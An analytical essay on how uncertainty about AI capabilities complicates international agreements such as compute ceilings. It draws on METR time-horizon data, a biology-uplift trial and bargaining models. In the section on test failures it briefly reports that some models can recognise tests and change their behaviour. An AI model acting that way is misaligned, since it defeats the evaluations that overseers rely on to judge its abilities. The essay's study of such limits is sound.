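# Uncertainty about AI capabilities as an obstacle to international agreement

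## What capability uncertainty is and what an agreement needs to know

Governments negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) know only partly what present systems can do, what the next ones will do, and what systems other countries have. This uncertainty covers the benefits of AI as much as its dangers. Scholars of international relations have long studied how missing knowledge affects treaties on weapons, pollution and trade. Since AI became a subject of diplomacy, they have begun to ask whether it presents the same difficulty or a new one.

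In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). According to the White House, China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Both sides know roughly what a ton of coal is worth and what it does, and a port official can weigh it. Suppose the AI dialogue went beyond an exchange of views and the delegates considered a limit on advanced systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines one option, a ceiling on the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to train a model.

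Each delegate would have to defend this ceiling at home without being able to say what their country would give up or what the ceiling would prevent. Finke points out that it would not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained beneath it. As a hypothetical example, if methods improve threefold a year, a training run at the ceiling will achieve after two years what would take nine times the compute today. If they improve sixfold a year, the figure is thirty-six. Nobody knows the rate in advance, or which abilities would appear at either level. The ceiling might narrowly rule out a new medicine, or it might easily allow a new weapon.

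### Capability, and three questions about it

A capability is something an AI system can do when used competently, even if no one has yet made it do so. For example, a model may be able to find flaws in banking software for months before a user thinks to ask in the right way. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and further training. A poor test result can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers didn't elicit its full ability.

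Capability uncertainty is not knowing what present or future AI systems can do. This includes positive capabilities, which bring benefits, and negative capabilities, which enable harm, but one ability is often both. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or help attackers exploit them. A government therefore cannot assume that an agreement could prevent the harms without also giving up benefits.

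The uncertainty divides into three questions, and a negotiator may be well informed on one and ignorant on another.

- What can present systems do? Testing can answer this in part, with the limits that elicitation sets.
- What will future systems do? Here there is nothing yet to test, and negotiators depend on forecasts.
- What can a rival's systems do? The rival may know the answer and have reasons to keep it quiet.

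### Who lacks the knowledge

It makes a large difference whether a fact is unknown to everyone or only to the other side. Shared ignorance concerns facts that no party knows, not even the system's developer. For example, nobody knows what a model trained two years from now at a given ceiling will be able to do, so no inspection can reveal it. Private information is a fact that one party knows and has reason to hide or misstate. A laboratory that has trained a model but not released it knows how the model scored on cyberattack tests, but a foreign government does not and has little reason to trust a reassuring answer.

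Model disagreement, also called "analytic uncertainty" by scholars, arises when parties with the same facts expect different results because they hold different theories. Two governments might read the same test reports, and one might conclude that more compute will soon yield systems beyond human control while the other expects the gains to level off. Exchanging data would do little to settle their disagreement because they already have the same data.

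Brian Rathbun (2007), in *Uncertain about Uncertainty*, showed that theorists of international relations had been using the word "uncertainty" for four different conditions. Realists, who stress the danger of a world without a government over states, mean fear of what others may intend. Rationalists mean ignorance, a lack of information that bargaining partners may withhold. Cognitivists, who study how leaders think, mean confusion, in which people have the information but struggle to interpret it. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape state interests, mean indeterminacy, in which norms and identities have yet to give events a settled meaning. All four occur in AI diplomacy, and the distinctions are useful mainly because the remedies differ. Disclosure reduces ignorance, but it may deepen confusion, and a state that fears its rival's intentions may find a candid account of the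 rival's systems more alarming than silence.

A second scheme sorts uncertainty by what it is about. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) separates uncertainty about behaviour, about preferences and about the state of the world. A state may be unsure whether others are secretly developing biological weapons that they have renounced (behaviour), or whether an arming neighbour wants security or conquest (preferences). Uncertainty about the state of the world concerns the consequences of actions. The paper's example is the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which several states claim although no one knows how much oil lies there. For the compute ceiling, the three uncertainties are whether the other side is training models above it, whether that side wants safety or dominance, and what a model at the ceiling would do.

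A rival's existing capabilities don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are a fact about the world, they result from past behaviour, and whether the rival's reports about them are credible depends on its preferences. Actual disputes also tend to involve more than one kind of uncertainty. Koremenos and colleagues cite the European restrictions on American beef from hormone-treated cattle. A World Trade Organization panel settled the scientific question, ruling that the hormones posed no health threat. Labels could then have let consumers choose, but doubts about whether anyone could monitor the labels were an obstacle. Better measurement of AI systems could similarly leave negotiators sure of what a model can do but unsure who has such a model.

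In the same scheme, Koremenos and colleagues expect uncertainty about behaviour to make cooperation harder in many cases, whereas uncertainty about the state of the world may make it easier under certain conditions. One reason is that a state has less cause to fight over a rule when it cannot foresee whether the rule will favour it. But they add that this kind of uncertainty can also worsen disputes over who gets what. Treaty clauses also address one kind of uncertainty but not another. Provisions for later adjustment, for example, help states deal with uncertainty about the world but do not reveal cheating.

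### Two games

Whether missing knowledge undermines an agreement depends on what the parties want, and two simple games describe the main possibilities. In a prisoners' dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off cooperating. An agreement then has to make defection unattractive, for example through inspection, penalties or the prospect of losing a long and valuable relationship. In a coordination game, each party wants to do its share provided the others do theirs, so the agreement can hold without penalties if each is assured that the others will.

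Writers on AI have described the contest between the United States and China in both ways. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the criticism that two racing powers would have too great an incentive to break an agreement and seize the lead. It answers that verification, or checking that others keep the agreement, reduces this incentive if it makes it hard for a defector to build a large lead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which an AI system causes a major problem and the international community shuts it down. Stopping all further development would then be ideal, but the United States and China each worry that the other will race ahead. This scenario is closer to a coordination game. Which description fits depends on how much each side values a lead and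 how much it fears the outcome of the race. Both judgments rest on guesses about AI capabilities, so the two governments may not agree on which game they are in.

In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, patient states can sustain cooperation by answering defection with defection, but only if they notice the other side's defection. Cooperation is therefore harder when states cannot clearly observe each other's behaviour. Koremenos and colleagues judge that a temptation to cheat combined with uncertainty about behaviour is substantially worse than either problem alone.

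### The four things an agreement needs

To agree on a limit, negotiators need to estimate what they would gain and lose from it, decide where to set it, judge what their rivals have, and choose something to limit that they can define and check.

The estimate comes first because a government compares the agreement with the world without it. The government weighs the harm that the limit would avert, multiplied by the chance that the limit works, against the benefits forgone and the expense and intrusion of inspection. For AI, all of these quantities are uncertain, and the benefits have been studied less than they deserve. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that AI's potential benefits had attracted less attention as subjects of international governance than its dangers. Leaders still consider the benefits. When Trump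 and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two positions may reflect different values or different guesses about the same unknown quantities, and a bargain is harder to reach because outsiders cannot easily tell which.

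In an agreement, a line marks where restrictions begin. Negotiators may not know where the danger begins (threshold uncertainty) or how bad it would be to cross that point (impact uncertainty). A temporary limit also requires a second line, at which the parties may relax it. Finke surveyed arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that gave specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. AI negotiators who want such a criterion would therefore have few models to copy.

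*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty premised on being able to see rivals' capabilities. Under it, the United States and China would coordinate to gain assurance that neither they nor anyone else is advancing AI capabilities. What each side asks for will also depend on how far ahead or behind it is. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that a country with a larger lead could accept conditions that track the real risk more closely but are harder to verify. Any public estimate of the lead is based on models that outsiders can examine, and the models that matter most in a negotiation may not be among them.

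The two governments' statements so far show why an agreement needs a definable object. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. "Involved" could mean choosing each target or approving a plan that a machine then carries out, and an inspector would have to look for different things in each case.

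Finke argues that conditions which capture the true level of risk are generally hard to verify, and that easily verified ones tend to miss the risk. A calendar date, for example, is clear but unrelated to safety. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) reports that Maas doubts states can usefully ban AI techniques, since these either serve good and bad ends alike or do not correspond to identifiable harms. Maas proposes to focus on capabilities instead. This would address what people actually fear, but it raises a related difficulty, because the rule would then depend on what governments know least about.

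### Five questions for comparing fields

Negotiators in other fields have faced some of these problems. Five questions help show where AI resembles those fields and where it differs.

1. Who lacks the knowledge? If everyone does, joint research may help; if one side hides it, the parties need inspection. With AI the holder is often a company. Private corporations develop most advanced systems and share too little about them, as the Carnegie Endowment paper complains, so a government may be ill informed about its own side.
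2. Are benefits as uncertain as harms? A state that knows what it is giving up can name a price for it, and others can offer to pay.
3. Can the dangerous thing be counted? Inspectors can count missiles and weigh chemicals. An ability has no such unit, though the chips that produce it do.
4. Does research shrink the uncertainty? Drilling would show how much oil lies under the Spratly Islands. AI research measures existing systems and at the same time creates new ones to be uncertain about.
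5. How fast does the object change? Finke expects states to revise their assessment of AI's risks and benefits more quickly than in other policy domains.

Whether AI is distinctive remains contested, and Chesterman offers some support for both sides. He contrasts climate change, a slow crisis on which scientists largely agree but states still struggle to act, with AI, which he calls "a fast-moving challenge with no consensus". But he also argues that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing law already covers, and he sees no need to overhaul regulation completely.

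Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, uses nuclear power and synthetic biology to argue that new technologies in general are hard to regulate strongly at an early stage, because their effects are uncertain and a few states hold most of the capacity. Both obstacles ease with time, but by then industries and institutions have grown up around the technology and change has become difficult. On this account, the present confusion over AI is normal for a young technology. But the account assumes that uncertainty eases as a technology matures, which may not happen with AI if each generation of systems brings new unknown abilities.

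Koremenos and colleagues write that in environmental affairs, states face enormous scientific uncertainty but much less uncertainty about one another's preferences. In the later Cold War, the superpowers knew each other's forces fairly well but were unsure of each other's aims. AI negotiators seem to be unsure of the science, each other's aims and each other's capabilities all at once. If AI is a special case, this combination is more likely to be the reason than any single gap in knowledge.

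## Why AI capabilities are hard to measure and predict

The scientific gap in knowledge comes first because even a company that hides nothing doesn't fully know what its own model can do. A claim such as "this model cannot help a beginner make a virus" is the result of several steps. The company trains the model, testers choose tasks, someone sets the model up to attempt them, and an analyst turns the results into a score. An official then treats the score as a statement about the real world, and perhaps about next year too. Each step loses information, and a negotiator usually sees only the final claim.

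### Abilities come out of training

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, its parameters, which determine how it responds to a text. In the first phase of training, a program adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of documents. In a later phase, post-training, developers adjust them further, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody writes instructions for translating Portuguese or finding a flaw in a web browser. Developers choose the data, the amount of compute and the tasks to reward, but no one can yet calculate from these choices what the model will be able to do, so developers have to test it to find out.

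Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how training choices can change a model's abilities. Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, and first removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. According to Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro is K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, so the same underlying model went from 33% to 81% even though Moonshot was trying to limit its hacking ability. One plausible reason is that Moonshot wanted to make the model better at writing software, which requires many of the same skills as attacking it.

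The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested K3 before its successor appeared, including how far it could get in exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The results did not show how capable K3 could become with more training.

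When K3.1 Pro launched, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the parameters. Publishing them also lets other people continue the training, and they could put the hacking material back.

### What a test can sample

Testers can try a model on only a small selection of the tasks people might use it for. Suppose a model fails all of fifty hacking tasks. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a success rate of nearly 6% on tasks of that kind. A much lower rate would be enough for a criminal who can attack a thousand targets automatically. This estimate is also valid only if the fifty tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter, and nobody has a complete list of harmful or beneficial uses to sample from.

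Testers also favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes. Developers favour the same tasks for reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. A government may want to know whether a model could shorten a drug trial or run a disinformation campaign, but tests are least useful for this kind of work because its results are slow and ambiguous.

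### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known general measure of progress. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fit a logistic curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve for a task that takes a human time *t* is:

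p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish an hour-long task. Success half the time is a low standard for many purposes. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks at most a quarter as long as its horizon.

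The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

Estimates for individual models have wide margins of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and relied on estimated times for the rest. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set and expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and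 the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed. METR attributed most such changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

Even a precise horizon would be difficult to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If this is right, a treaty that allowed models to become "twice as capable" would have no fixed meaning.

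### Elicitation and running compute

A score also depends on the people and software around the model. Testers usually place it in a scaffold, a program that sends it prompts, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. When METR moved its tests to a new software system, it ran five models under both the old and the new one. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better under the old system. o3's horizon was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new one. On the enlarged set of tasks, METR compared three models and found only minor differences. The choice between two competent set-ups therefore seems to matter little, at least for tasks like these. Knowing whether a set-up was competent is harder, especially when the developer would benefit from a low score.

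Running compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, can make a larger difference. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten will solve it about 88% of the time if it can make twenty independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. A well-funded state agency might therefore get results that testers with a smaller budget never saw. This works only where someone can easily tell success from failure. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a doctor can't try twenty treatments on a patient and keep the best.

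A clear success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A state that wants reassurance that a rival's model *cannot* do something therefore needs the kind of evidence that tests are worst at providing.

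### When the tests run out

A test stops being informative once models can solve nearly all of it, a problem researchers call saturation. Two models that both score 98% may differ greatly in their ability to solve harder problems. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that even its enlarged set of tasks included relatively few that the latest models could not perform.

Testers can respond by writing harder tasks, but these take people longer and so cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on every task. The timing alone would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will reach 108 hours by the summer of 2027, and the same exercise with tasks of that length would take 10,800 hours.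 A government could afford this, but it might find it harder to recruit enough specialists and finish the work before the next models arrive.

METR has also added more open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models had also improved on the tasks that are hard to score. Human judges have to assess work on those harder-to-score tasks and may disagree about its quality, so the most informative tests that remain are becoming slower and less exact.

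### From the score to real use

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of AI's capabilities and risks with contributions from more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, concluded that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct". One reason, according to Briefly's summary, *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, is that tests increasingly fail to reflect how systems behave once people are using them.

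Biology is the best-studied case. By 2025 leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and officials worried that they would help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models helped beginners in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

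The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

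Some of the gap between written tests and laboratory results may come from poor elicitation. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The models also often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

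The trial gives reason for caution about later models too, because a high score on a written test may overstate how much a beginner can do at a laboratory bench. But its results come from the models of mid-2025. METR put the horizon of o3, one of the models available to participants, at about two hours, compared with up to 27 hours for public models now. METR measures this mainly on software tasks, so the increase can't be converted into laboratory skill, but it would be rash to assume that laboratory help has not improved at all. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and note that experts can make better use of AI suggestions than beginners can. One delegation could emphasise the trial's finding that AI made no significant difference, while another could emphasise that the best estimate was a 40% increase with models that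 are now out of date.

Software work inside the AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI reports that its AI agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In METR's terms, this suggests a time horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the highest figure on METR's tasks. Yet people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes.

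*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizon estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam responds to several objections, including that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacked, may be far ahead. The internal figures also have a sampling problem, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may delegate harder ones as the models improve. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be only an artefact, and it means that a government's view of AI capabilities will depend heavily on which figures its advisers use.

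Better access may not settle such questions. METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Inspectors under a treaty would probably get less cooperation from a rival state's companies than METR got from Anthropic, and their conclusions would have to satisfy both governments.

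### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Negotiators also need to know what models will be able to do while an agreement is in force. METR's average measure has risen fairly smoothly. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and later grew faster. In early 2026 *METR time horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The November figures still imply about the same rate, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

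Individual forecasts have missed in both directions. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes reasonably strong earlier arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but no such jump occurred. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* concludes that a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 had been too cautious. The best model stood at about five hours when the forecast was made, and Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after that model, reached about 12. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the original forecast, although the comparison is loose because the tasks were new.

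Particular abilities improve less regularly than averages, partly because small gains in reliability compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a task has thirty steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task in 4% of attempts. At 95% per step the figure is 21%, and at 99% it is 74%. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. An average over hundreds of tasks smooths out these jumps because they happen at different times.

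Before the results of the biology trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well the participants would do and how much AI would help. Other forecasts have underestimated AI progress, so negotiators can't correct for such errors by assuming that experts always expect too much.

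### How far trends can guide policy

For some decisions, the trends may be predictable enough. A government deciding how often to review a rule, or how many testers to hire, needs to know how fast capabilities are improving more than their exact level, and the speed is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains unchecked. Policy advisers already use METR's chart of the trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International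 AI Safety Report and discusses what it implies for forward-looking policy.

An official who started from the one-hour horizon of March 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. The highest figure by then was 27 hours, which the official would not have expected until about December 2027. The official would have been right about the direction but roughly a year late, though METR changed its tasks in between. A cautious government can allow for an error of that size by preparing early, but it is more serious for a treaty that takes several years to negotiate and ratify.

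Small differences in the doubling time also produce large differences in forecasts over the life of an agreement. A time horizon of 27 hours that doubled every seven months would reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, after two years. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Both rates come from measurements METR made at different times. Negotiators could not tell from either figure whether the models of late 2028 could design a vaccine or a pathogen, which is closer to what they would be bargaining about.

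## How unknown benefits and harms upset the bargain

A government must decide whether to sign a limit on the AI models of late 2028 without knowing whether they will design vaccines or pathogens. If it weights each harm and benefit by its probability, it should sign when the expected harm the limit prevents is greater than the expected benefit lost plus the cost of inspections.

Uncertainty need not upset this calculation. A risk-neutral government, one that cares only about the average outcome weighted by probability, treats a 10% chance of losing 300 like a certain loss of 30. *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad, 2005) notes that uncertainty alone should therefore have little effect on such a decision-maker's choices. The bargain becomes harder to reach when governments that lack the facts assign different probabilities to the same event.

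### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a limit on advanced AI forgoes a benefit of 100 with probability *p* and avoids a loss of 300 with probability *q*. Two states, A and B, face the same stakes. For each of them, signing is worth

V = 300q − 100p

so the limit is worth having only if *q* is more than a third of *p*. The two states read the same test reports and reach different estimates.

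| | p | q | Expected loss avoided | Expected benefit forgone | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| State B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 | 30 | +30 |

B wants the limit and could pay A to accept it. But A needs at least 30 and B will pay at most 30, so the payment would use up everything B hoped to gain. Even the cost of a single inspector would then prevent a deal. If A put the chance of the benefit at 0.7, it would need 40, which is more than B would pay.

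The states could instead try to persuade each other, but agreeing on the figures might not produce a treaty. If A adopted B's figures, both would expect to gain 30 and would sign without any payment, but if B adopted A's, both would refuse. If they split the difference, with *p* at 0.45 and *q* at 0.15, neither would expect to gain or lose from the limit.

Direct payments between countries are also very difficult politically, according to Kolstad, so governments often disguise them by linking unrelated issues. For example, Canada may have received a generous share of the gains from developing the Columbia River basin in return for better defence support to the United States. An AI bargain would be harder still because the states disagree about the value of what B would be paying A to give up. A values it at 60 and B at 30, and neither has seen it.

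A would also have a reason to exaggerate. *How Uncertainty About Outside Options Impedes International Cooperation* models states that must compensate partners for their losses from a demanding agreement. A state that would lose little has an incentive to claim large losses, either to receive compensation or to avoid paying it. This incentive blocks deep cooperation even when the total gains would be enough to compensate every loser, and the state with more to lose sometimes offers to pay the one with less to lose. In an AI negotiation, a government could claim that a ceiling would cost it a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and its partners would struggle to show that it didn't believe this.

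A and B could write a contract in which the payment depends on who turns out to be right. Kolstad notes that such contracts would remove much of the bargaining problem, but he leaves them out of his model because he thinks political realities make them unlikely. For AI, if the limit works, the parties would also have no event on which to base the payment, because nobody would observe the benefit that the limit ruled out.

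### One ability with two uses

One ability can produce both the benefit and the harm, which the example so far has treated as separate. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that specialised biology models usually do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Depending on what it binds to, a protein might block a virus from entering a cell or might be a toxin. The result gives a government some reason to raise both *p* and *q*. How much to raise each depends on later steps that the tests did not cover, such as clinical trials for a drug or production and delivery for a weapon.

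If evidence showed that AI was twice as powerful as both states had assumed, and so doubled the benefit and the harm, signing would be worth −60 to A and +60 to B. The states would be further apart than before, and B would still have to pay A its entire gain to make up for A's loss. B might expect a demonstration of AI's capabilities to alarm A, but the demonstration might only convince A that it had more to lose by signing.

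Evidence can also change the probabilities, and its effect on the bargain depends on how much each one changes. If a new result adds ten percentage points to both *p* and *q*, signing is worth −10 to A and +50 to B. B could then pay A 30, and each would come out 20 ahead. But if the result adds twenty points to *p* and only five to *q*, the values are −35 and +25, and no payment can leave both better off. Negotiators therefore can't tell whether an agreement has become easier to reach just from news that AI has become more capable. They need to know whether the new ability helps attackers more than it helps everyone else, and capability tests rarely measure this.

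### Ordinary technology or transformation

Governments also differ about how soon any large effect will arrive. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute presents AI as a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. On this view, a better model changes the economy only after people build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around them, which takes decades. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit from it.

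Adoption is slowed further where errors have serious consequences. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed highly accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool relied partly on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

Current economic estimates are broadly consistent with this account. According to the essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The top of that productivity range is seven times the bottom, even though the estimate covers effects that had already occurred. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US economic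 output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

These figures are a poor guide to the benefits that would be lost under a ceiling. Spending on a data centre adds to output whether or not its models prove useful, and a drug that AI helps to discover may not affect the economy for ten years. The 2024 figures are also based on much weaker models than today's. However, the essay's argument does not depend on slow technical progress, because it rests on the prediction that organisations will adapt slowly however fast AI methods improve.

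The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence is based on the opposite expectation, that further progress could soon produce systems beyond human control. To see how such views affect a state's position, suppose a limit lasts ten years and has the same hypothetical stakes as before.

| Expectation for the ten years | p | q | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion, few large effects | 0.1 | 0.01 | −7 |
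| Transformation, mostly safe | 0.8 | 0.1 | −50 |
| Transformation, often dangerous | 0.8 | 0.4 | +40 |

The two governments that expect transformation disagree most about the limit, although they agree about how powerful AI will become. The government that expects slow change and the one that expects a safe transformation both refuse the limit, but the first would accept it for a much smaller payment. A supporter of the limit might therefore do better to compensate sceptical governments than to persuade them that AI will be transformative, since they might then expect the transformation to be safe and require a larger payment.

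Sceptics could still object on principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. It also argues that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use rather than its development, so a government that agreed might doubt that a ceiling on training would prevent much harm.

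States without leading AI firms may have more reason to sign. Rabitz argues that unequal technological capacity inclines some states towards a technology's benefits and others towards its costs. Suppose that such a state shares A's probabilities but expects only a fifth of the benefit, because the profits and the strategic lead would go to others. It forgoes 12 in expected benefit and avoids 30 in expected harm, so it gains 18 by signing. If diffusion is slow, it may give up even less at first, since its hospitals and firms will take years to make full use of existing models.

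But a country with few doctors might value AI diagnosis more than a country with many, so a limit could harm it more than one would expect for a country without AI firms. It might also fear that a long-lasting ceiling would preserve the present ranking of countries, or that the leading states would keep the best permitted systems for themselves. A country that makes chips or servers could also lose heavily from a ceiling without having an AI developer of its own, because, according to Furman, most of the money spent on American data centres goes on imports.

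### When governments believe different theories

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when governments were trying to coordinate their economic policies. Iida (1993), whose argument Kolstad summarises, distinguished strategic uncertainty, which is about the other players, from analytic uncertainty, which is about how the economy works and therefore what each player will gain. In Iida's version, nobody knows the relevant facts until after the agreement takes effect, so analytic uncertainty is closer to shared ignorance than to disagreement between theories. Iida used a simple example to argue that this uncertainty tends to hinder cooperation.

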